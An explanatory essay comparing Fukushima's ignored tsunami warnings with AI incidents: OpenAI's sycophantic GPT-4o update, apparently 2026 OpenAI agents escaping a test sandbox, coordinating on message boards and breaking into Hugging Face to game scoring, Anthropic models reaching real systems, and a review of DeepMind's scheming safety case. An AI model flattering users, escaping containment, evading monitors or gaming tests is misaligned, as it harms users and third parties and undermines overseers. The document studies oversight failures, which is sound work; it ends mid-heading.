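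The owner of another nuclear plant, Tokai No. 2, accepted a wave source model from outside. Ibaraki Prefecture, south of Fukushima, had produced it in 2007 for its own disaster planning. By TEPCO's account, the owner used the model, raised its estimated tsunami height from 4.9 metres to 5.7, and built higher walls around its pump room. The 2011 tsunami reached 5.4 metres there. The walls were a much cheaper change than the one TEPCO faced, so the comparison does not show that TEPCO's choice was easy.

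Rough numbers suggest that even a doubtful warning deserved an expensive response. Suppose the defences cost 50 billion yen and a meltdown costs 13.3 trillion, the damages that a court later calculated. The defences are worth building if their chance of preventing a meltdown is above

50 billion / 13.3 trillion ≈ 0.4%.

The assessment gave a 20% chance of an earthquake somewhere along the trench within 30 years. If a tenth of that applied to Fukushima, the chance there was 2%. Even if managers gave the assessment only a one-in-five chance of being right, the risk was still 0.4%, enough to justify paying for defences if they worked. These inputs are guesses, and managers in 2008 did not know what a meltdown would cost, but disagreement among experts did not make the risk negligible.

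In October 2012, TEPCO admitted that it had known its defences against natural disasters were insufficient. According to Yahoo News (2012), the company attributed its inaction partly to a "latent fear" that it would have to shut the plant down until it had made improvements.

### What the inquiry and the courts decided

In *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (NAIIC, 2012), a commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident "clearly 'manmade'" and said its direct causes were foreseeable. It found that TEPCO and its regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. The commission blamed the organisations and the system of regulation rather than the competence of any individual.

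Prosecutors twice declined to charge TEPCO's executives, but court-appointed lawyers indicted three of them in 2016 over the deaths of 44 people, mostly sick or elderly evacuees. A Tokyo court acquitted them in 2019, ruling that they could not have foreseen the disaster, as World Nuclear News' *Court clears three former Tepco executives* reported. The third defendant had died by the time the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and another former vice-president in March 2025. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the acquittals became final on 11 March, exactly 14 years after the tsunami.

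The civil courts disagreed. In July 2022 a Tokyo district court ordered four former executives to pay 13.32 trillion yen ($97 billion) in a shareholder lawsuit, according to Fortune (2022). The judges considered the 2002 assessment reliable enough to require action, and found that the executives had put off decisions instead. In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned that ruling, as JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) reported. The High Court held that the tsunami was not foreseeable. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the presiding judge said that TEPCO should have respected the assessment, but that it was not enough to require urgent construction. The shareholders said they would appeal.

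The acquittals are compatible with the commission's criticism of TEPCO, because a company can neglect a danger without any of its executives committing a crime. The commission and the courts do disagree about whether the tsunami was foreseeable. The commission has the better case if "foreseeable" means that TEPCO had specific reasons to prepare for a wave of that height, but the courts may still be right that the evidence was too weak to make individuals liable. The commission also lacked some of the most damaging evidence, because the engineers' accounts of 2008 and 2009 became public only between 2017 and 2019.

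Judges have also doubted that government action would have prevented the accident. The Supreme Court cleared the state of liability in June 2022, and lower courts have followed it. In September 2026 an Osaka court ordered TEPCO to pay about 90 million yen to some of 221 evacuees but rejected their claim against the government. Xinhua, the Chinese news agency, reported in *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者* (2026) that the judges thought the accident would have been hard to avoid even if the state had regulated TEPCO.

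Whether TEPCO could have prevented the accident depends on which defences it would have built, and when. A breakwater begun in July 2008 would not have been ready until about 2012. A wall only on the south side, where the 2008 calculation put the highest water, might have failed against a wave that flooded almost the whole area around the reactors. But according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022), the Tokyo district court found in 2022 that TEPCO could have completed protective measures in about two years, which would have been in time. If TEPCO had run the simulation that NISA requested in 2002, it would have had more than eight years, enough to build the breakwater as well.

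## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, some OpenAI employees doubted an update to the company's chatbot, ChatGPT. Unlike TEPCO's engineers, who could show their managers a calculation, they had only an impression that something was wrong, and the test results looked good. OpenAI released the update, and within days users were complaining that ChatGPT flattered them absurdly. The company withdrew the update and published an account of its mistake, and employees later gave reporters more details.

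### How training on approval produces flattery

Sycophancy in an AI model is a tendency to tell users what pleases them, even when it is false or bad for them. It includes giving empty praise, agreeing with mistaken beliefs, and encouraging reckless plans.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how training can cause sycophancy. In a stage called reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, the company scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

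People often like answers that agree with them, so a lot depends on how much their approval counts. Suppose that someone asks about a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 8 out of 10 for quality and 4 for approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If approval makes up a share w of the total, the scores are

honest: 8(1 − w) + 4w

flattering: 6(1 − w) + 9w

When approval counts for 20% of the score, the honest answer wins by 7.2 to 6.6. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.4. The flattering answer wins whenever the weight on approval, w, is above 2/7 (about 29%), even if nobody at the company wants a flattering model.

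OpenAI has not published the real weights of its reward signals, but it describes a similar shift. The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

### The update and the rollback

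The update was a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that one user asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". In a more worrying case, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which cites Bloomberg.

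On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker claimed to have extracted both versions, with an instruction to "match the user's vibe" in the old one and to avoid "sycophantic flattery" in the new one. On Monday the company started restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

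### What OpenAI's staff knew

Sycophancy was already a known risk. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave, discouraged it. A researcher had warned about "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI's own staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on the chatbot.

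Some employees had worried about vulnerable users for years. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how one of its models answered questions about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, and found some replies disturbing. Krueger told the Times that some of the later harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Signs also came from outside the company in March 2025, when OpenAI's leaders received a series of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Sam Altman, the chief executive, asked colleagues to look into it.

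Before releasing a model, OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to it, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some of them reported that the April version "felt" slightly off. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the model was too eager to validate users, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy.

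Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem on Slack but did not report it in the formal review. But if the Times is right, OpenAI's statement that "we didn't catch this before launch" is too generous, because some of its staff had caught the problem. This would then be a case of insiders knowing about a risk but not acting on it.

### Why the numbers looked good

OpenAI's automated tests, which covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, had mostly gone well. The company had also run an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users who tried the new version with those of other users. The group liked the new version's answers and, according to four employees, was more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI chose these results over a few testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The programmer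 Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated and A/B tests over the vibe checks.

The A/B test was a poor check on flattery because more thumbs-ups counted as evidence that the model was ready, and a thumbs-up had also raised an answer's score in training. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would do well in both training and the test. The automated tests and safety checks did not depend on pleasing users, but none specifically measured sycophancy, so the testers' impressions were OpenAI's main warning.

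### A test that can stop a release

If someone says that OpenAI had already thought of sycophancy, they could mean any of three things:

- OpenAI knew that its models might flatter users.
- OpenAI tested new models for flattery before releasing them.
- A bad result on that test could stop a release.

In April 2025, OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although employees told the Times that they were working on one. The tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI was also starting to test for deception and hallucinations, which are false statements that models make up, but used those results more to track progress than to block launches.

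A release gate is a test or condition that a product must satisfy before release. It is one of the best signs that insiders really anticipated a risk, because it connects their analysis to a decision. Unlike a document such as the Model Spec, a gate requires the company to choose what to measure, how bad a result is unacceptable and who can make an exception. The company has to make these choices before it knows the result, when it has less reason to argue that a particular failure doesn't matter.

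For example, OpenAI could have required every update to be no more sycophantic than the version it replaced. Someone would then have had to compare the two versions in April, and if the new one had failed, a manager would have had to delay it or take responsibility for an exception. But the older version was a poor standard. Altman admitted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and these included the March version that OpenAI rolled back to.

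OpenAI promised several changes after the incident:

- It would treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to its release process.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a new version early.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

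OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement that came out a few days earlier, also said the company would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

If OpenAI kept the first promise, the testers' doubts would now be enough to stop an update like April's. But the promise set no threshold, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company has kept it. OpenAI has since been more explicit about the checks a model must pass. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with a new model, mentions "blocking" evaluations of whether the model behaves as intended, which the company runs before its own staff use the model widely. OpenAI introduced these evaluations after its models' intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

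### What small tests can miss

OpenAI also argued that no set of tests will catch everything, and that real-world use helps it find subtle problems such as changes in tone. This argument has some merit. If a model gives a harmful reply in one conversation out of 10,000, a test with 1,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of including at least one. But about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in April 2025, and if each had one conversation a week, about 50,000 of them would get a harmful reply every week.

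The company's explanation is a good one for missing a rare fault, but the flattery in April does not seem to have been rare. Users noticed it almost at once, and the testers had sensed a problem without seeing millions of conversations. A small test for flattery would probably have found it. The company's argument is stronger for harms that build up over weeks of use, which a short test cannot show.

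OpenAI later found a way to make its tests more like real use. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations, removing the old model's reply and having the new model write a new one. Researchers used about 1.3 million conversations to estimate how often new models would misbehave after release, and the estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. The method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. It also simulates only one reply at a time, so it does not show how a long conversation with the new model would develop.

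### Whether the fix lasted

The next default model, GPT-5, came out in August 2025. During training, OpenAI scored its answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that on a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. The improvement is large, but OpenAI was testing for a quality it had trained the model to score well on.

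The commercial pressure continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for the models that became ChatGPT's defaults in August 2026, has no section on sycophancy. It includes scores for emotional reliance, for which OpenAI created a test in October 2025. The company may still test for flattery without publishing the results.

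According to the same report, 90.1% of the replies from GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated conversations about self-harm complied with OpenAI's policies, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced. OpenAI released it anyway, because trials with real users had not shown an increase in undesirable replies, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. OpenAI had better evidence than in April 2025, when it relied on whether people liked the model, but a significantly worse score on this safety test was evidently not enough to stop a release.

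Independent researchers have found that some sycophancy remains throughout the industry. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 standard messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including versions of GPT-5.6. Each message described a decision and which way the user was leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and there was no significant trend after 2024. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's figures, because a model can stop overpraising ideas and still favour the user's side. The researchers used the interface for programmers, and a model's sycophancy can differ between that interface and the chat app, according to *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026).

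It is less clear whether users want more flattery. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot agreed with them enjoyed it more, but those whose chatbot challenged them felt they had learned more. An ordinary chatbot had nearly the same effects as the agreeable one. When Conlon and Schwardmann made an ordinary chatbot even more sycophantic, people liked it slightly less. Companies may already have settled on about as much flattery as most users enjoy.

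The evidence on harm is also mixed. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, summarises a study by Cheng and colleagues in *Science*, which found that people who discussed a conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that ordinary AI advice made 1,500 people's decisions less extreme, bringing those who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, apparently because the models also gave them useful information. Of 249 researchers surveyed about this experiment, 82% predicted the opposite. The results may differ partly because Cheng's team compared a flattering model with one that avoided flattery, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary model with no AI at all. Neither experiment shows what happens to vulnerable people who talk to a chatbot for hours every day.

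The most serious allegations involve mental health crises. The Times found nearly 50 cases that occurred during conversations with ChatGPT, including three deaths. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026) reported that their case would bring the issue before a jury. Raine had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, so the April update cannot have been the original cause.

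Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025. They allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative, according to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう's *OpenAIがGPT-4oの迎合性への社内警告を無視して早期公開し自殺や妄想を招いたとして7件の訴訟を起こされた*, a Japanese page that relays the Associated Press. In October 2026, eight US states also sued over what Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* describes as risks to vulnerable users. A trial in any of these cases may make OpenAI's internal messages public, as the Fukushima trials did with TEPCO's, and show how clearly the testers had identified the problem.

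## The 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026 its staff discovered that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, had broken into its systems. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing its models' ability to hack. They had left the isolated environment that was supposed to contain them. OpenAI did not realise this until a week after the attack ended, although its staff had noticed related behaviour since May. Some employees had also seen signs of the problem with the flattering update of April 2025, but this time the harm was to another company.

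### What OpenAI's staff noticed before the attack

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an internal team noticed around 26 May that an agent was using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI had not given the agents in these runs a way to talk to each other.

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the company's research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

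Late on 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service that many tests shared. Responders investigated the next day and found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses they knew about, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. By 8 July agents had found new ways to communicate and get online. The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, two weeks after the on-call staff had let the test continue.

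OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the 5 July incident were not aware of the message board or its significance. Yet a team had seen a similar board in May, and responders had traced an alert to one eight days before the incident. Several OpenAI researchers told outside investigators that the models had tended to create such boards since at least May (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The researchers said this after the attack, so it is unclear how many of them had known at the time.

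The leaders therefore treated the outage as a security fault and repaired the service. This was reasonable but incomplete, because the repairs did not address the models' tendency to look for a way out.

In June the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. OpenAI later conceded that some of these early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

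### Why Hugging Face recognised the attack first

Hugging Face's monitoring software used AI to sort through security alerts, and several signals together revealed the break-in. The company then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, correctly concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack, and noted that the system seemed to be built on a tool for security research. But the company did not know which model was responsible.

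OpenAI read the announcement and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer asking whether its data was affected. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and three other people told Reuters that the companies first communicated on 20 July, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. These four people may not have counted a routine customer enquiry.

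On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving internal accounts, but nothing yet connected it to Hugging Face. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere online. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack, and that the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its investigation. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

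Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it but not who, while OpenAI had records of the agents but did not know that they had attacked anyone. OpenAI's own tool raised the alert of 19 July, so its staff might eventually have uncovered the agents' activity without help, but they confirmed the link to the attack by comparing evidence with Hugging Face.

The attack harmed Hugging Face, so the company had an urgent reason to investigate, and its log covered the attack on its systems from beginning to end. At OpenAI, by contrast, different people had seen the signs in May, June and July. OpenAI also often runs many tests at once, which makes it hard for employees to monitor everything, according to Fox Business' account of the Reuters report.

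OpenAI's staff also had to spot dangerous hacking in a place where agents were supposed to hack. Suppose that there is a 1% chance of a real breach, and that a breach sets off an alarm 90% of the time. On an ordinary company's network, harmless activity might set off the same alarm only 0.1% of the time. During a hacking test, it might do so 30% of the time. The chance that an alarm means a real breach is then

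ordinary network: (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 90%

hacking test: (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.3) ≈ 3%

These figures are invented, but they show how competent staff could dismiss an alert like the one on 27 June. They do less to excuse restarting the tests on 7 July, after responders had found agents in control of a service that other work depended on.

Software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, a different kind of monitoring, might have helped. OpenAI already used such software, but mainly to monitor employees' use of models for coding. The company says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

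### The investigation by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. Three of their researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had planned only the first visit. It initially provided about 285 transcripts of the agents' work, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the researchers pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and eventually supplied a much more complete set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts.

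The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring system. Media accounts had instead described the attack as an attempt to steal the test answers, as Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

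But OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigators did not study the behaviour in May, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or how its staff had responded. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and their remit did not include checking its claims. The public account of who noticed what, and why nobody stopped the tests, therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

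Another problem was the volume of material, as many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need almost ten years to read all 1,300 transcripts if each contained a million words. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, even though agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. It made errors, some of which they did not catch for a while, and often accepted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. They saw no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule it out.

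Wijk and colleagues were unusually open about their relationship with OpenAI. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free access to its models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and they said they had marked every removal that was important to their conclusions. They worried that treating OpenAI harshly might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and admitted that this had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

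According to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), critics asked why OpenAI had allowed only six days and such a narrow scope, and why it had not halted the test when it discovered the message board. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR itself has said thorough investigations need more access, including the ability to search training data for similar incidents. More evidence may emerge in legal proceedings. Alabama's attorney general has issued a subpoena, and 15 states had earlier told OpenAI to preserve its documents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

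### Who found Anthropic's incidents

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. By the next day, the company had found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Neither Anthropic nor the contractor that built the tests had noticed.

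The first search missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's staff found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR to review. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found another case in its own work. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. According to the technical paper that Willison quotes, agents took unauthorised action online in 19 of 122 attempts at two challenges. AISI believes these actions did no real harm.

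| Incident (2026) | When it happened | Who found it | When they found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | By 16 July |
| Three incidents with Claude models | April or later | Anthropic | 24 July |
| Fourth incident with a Claude model | January | Anthropic | August |
| Claude Mythos 5 in a British test | 25–28 July | AISI | By 4 August |

Anthropic discovered its incidents itself. It was able to reach two of the three organisations affected by the first three incidents, and neither had noticed anything. Victims therefore can't be relied on to notice an intrusion. Hugging Face faced thousands of actions over a weekend, which are much harder to miss than a small intrusion.

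Anthropic had held the evidence for up to seven months but started looking only because of an attack that Hugging Face had discovered and OpenAI had admitted. It found the fourth incident because it was preparing for an outside review. In both cases, outsiders gave Anthropic a reason to look, though they didn't know what it would find.

Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July, it wrote that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, which had apparently believed everything they attacked was simulated. In September, Anthropic said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. It now thought the models had dismissed strong evidence that the systems were real and had behaved recklessly. Anthropic agreed to give METR an initial eight weeks to investigate, with access to staff and transcripts from outside the period of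 the incidents.

### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

On 24 July OpenAI called the attack "an unprecedented incident", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that models now have so many abilities that one can lose track of any particular one. Both remarks make the attack sound hard to foresee, though neither quite claims that nobody could have foreseen it.

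The general tendency was well known. OpenAI's summary of the incident mentions an experiment from a decade earlier in which an agent in a boat-racing game kept hitting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. On 19 May 2026, METR published a risk report with a section on how agents often violated constraints and acted deceptively when facing hard tasks. About a week later, OpenAI's team noticed an agent behaving similarly.

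People also publicly discussed whether test environments could contain such models. Anthropic had reported that an early version of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, got around restrictions during testing, though Mentat's *Mythos sandbox escape* notes that this was not a full escape from containment. Foxxe Labs' *Sandbox Escape and Supply Chain Risks* responded by asking how researchers can safely test a model's dangerous abilities if it can escape.

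Reports of further warnings inside OpenAI are harder to assess. Unnamed people told Reuters that agents had left notes explaining how to evade the company's controls, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. But Reuters could not establish a link to the July attack, according to CTech. *What happened*, a commentary on the incident, cites media reports that someone had warned OpenAI that its training methods could lead to such an incident. Outsiders cannot tell how specific that warning was without its text and date.

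The scale of the attack seems to have surprised well-informed people. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, titled her account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Anthropic had described milder forms of its models' misbehaviour in earlier safety reports, but acknowledged that its testing had not anticipated the incidents it found.

It would be unfair to blame OpenAI for failing to predict that hundreds of agents would jointly attack another company. But its staff did not need to predict that to stop the test on 27 June, or to find out why agents kept building message boards before restarting on 7 July. A pause might not have prevented every later incident, since similar behaviour had appeared during training, but it would have cost much less than the breakwater TEPCO considered.

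## What outside reviewers found in AI companies' written safety arguments

METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's agents only after the attack on Hugging Face. Some AI companies publish arguments that their models are safe, and outsiders can check these for mistakes before anything goes wrong.

A safety case, like the one for the Nimrod aircraft, usually breaks the conclusion that a system is safe enough into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. In a risk report, a company estimates how much danger its models pose and explains its reasoning, and it may acknowledge that some risk remains.

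Reviewers have had very different levels of access. One group studied a safety case by Google DeepMind and had almost no contact with the company. METR, which reviewed three of Anthropic's risk assessments, could read confidential material and ask staff questions.

### DeepMind's argument about scheming

In May 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind published a safety case for the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It dealt with scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Proving that a model has no such goals is very hard, so they argued that Gemini could not cause severe harm even if it had them.

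The argument depends on two abilities. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is the ability to learn and use facts about oneself and one's surroundings, such as the fact that one is an AI model under test. The argument has two branches:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
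2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both statements are true, the conclusion follows. To support the first, DeepMind's researchers reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to succeed. To support the second, they ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and concluded that Gemini lacked that skill.

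### Whether severe harm requires stealth

Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, challenged both branches of DeepMind's argument. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in all. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers praised the company for setting out its argument unusually clearly and for releasing its tests.

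The reviewers' main objection is that people have caused enormous harm without hiding what they were doing. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders within 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, ordinary checks failed to stop the change.

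DeepMind had written that humans under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm". The CrowdStrike outage is a counterexample to that claim as written. DeepMind did not define severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Knight Capital is a weaker example because it lost less than $500 million.

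DeepMind could reply that it meant deliberate sabotage. Companies have defences against saboteurs, such as background checks and the threat of prison, that don't prevent honest mistakes, so an accident is a poor test of how well a company can stop someone who intends harm. But those defences don't work on an AI model. Barrett and colleagues also understood that DeepMind had worded its main claim broadly on purpose, because DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

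The accidents therefore refute the broad claim but only cast doubt on the narrower one about scheming. They show that a harmful change can get through without expert stealth, but they don't show how often this would happen. Companies install huge numbers of updates, and very few cause disasters. The reviewers mention a more relevant case only in passing. In 2008, the French bank Société Générale lost billions of euros through a trader who had concealed his bets. He deliberately deceived his employer while under ordinary oversight, which is much closer to scheming than a faulty update is.

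### Weaknesses in the tests

The reviewers also found that the eleven tests of situational awareness were mostly variations on one test. Nine of them checked whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish a task, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. Suppose a model with basic awareness would still fail any given test half the time. It would fail all of eleven independent tests only once in 2,048 attempts, but it would fail all of three independent tests once in eight attempts.

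Two of the five stealth tests gave DeepMind's claim real support, and two counted weakly against it. In one of the latter two, models swayed people's decisions undetected 35–56% of the time. The reviewers concluded that the results were moderate evidence that Gemini lacked expert stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak evidence that this was true in real use.

DeepMind mostly tested the model without the tools, memory and access to company documents that it may have in real use. These could tell the model things it would never have worked out alone. DeepMind also cited a paper to show that severe harm requires situational awareness, but the same paper describes failures that don't require it.

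### What the reviewers could not tell

Several basic facts were missing from the public documents. Barrett and colleagues could not tell:

- whether DeepMind used the safety case to decide on deployment or wrote it as research;
- whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees;
- whether the claim covered only the model or also its tools, memory and monitoring;
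- who would check the model's work, and who could stop it;
- whether DeepMind had done a formal analysis of hazards but kept it private.

How much proof readers should expect from the document depends on its purpose. The reviewers applied the standard for a deployment decision. For systems that could cause severe harm, safety engineers typically want to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which no one can do just by watching how a model behaves in tests. Falling short of this standard is less of a fault if DeepMind meant the paper as research. The reviewers themselves said the gaps reflected the state of the field.

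Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that the model card, a standard summary of a model's safety tests, was still missing. The safety case followed in May, and the model card that Google eventually published cites it. DeepMind may have had its results before the launch, but the public could not read its reasoning until afterwards.

The published review includes no response from DeepMind to the objections, and the company does not appear to have replied publicly since. Some of the questions about its policies may be out of date because the review used the previous version of DeepMind's safety framework. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists a new version from 17 April 2026, ten days before the review's date.

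### How much DeepMind had already said

DeepMind had already written down many of the objections itself. An appendix to the review lists 20 ways the argument could fail and marks ten as already noted by the company. For example, DeepMind had written that a model might act faster than people could supervise it, that commercial pressure might weaken oversight, and that a model might deliberately do badly on tests. DeepMind may also have noted an eleventh, that the pass mark for situational awareness was arbitrary, since the reviewers elsewhere quote the company calling its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

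However, DeepMind had not resolved these problems. It acknowledged that they were important but said that its conclusion would hold for the near future. According to the reviewers, it neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why that risk was acceptable.

The problems were fairly easy to find. Each reviewer wrote down their doubts after a first reading, and together these notes already contained many of the final criticisms. Reviewers with more experience in AI and safety engineering spotted more of the problems on that first reading.

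The reviewers also drew up their own list of ways an AI model could cause harm inside Google. In one scenario, a researcher tests an agent in a badly isolated environment with internet access and powerful credentials, and the agent gains a foothold outside the company. They also warned that many copies of a model might coordinate through shared resources. Less than three months later, OpenAI's agents used shared message boards and broke into Hugging Face. This supports the reviewers' view that DeepMind had considered too few routes to harm. Their warnings were not a precise prediction, though, because they were writing about Google and their list also included robots and biological weapons.

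### METR's first review of Anthropic

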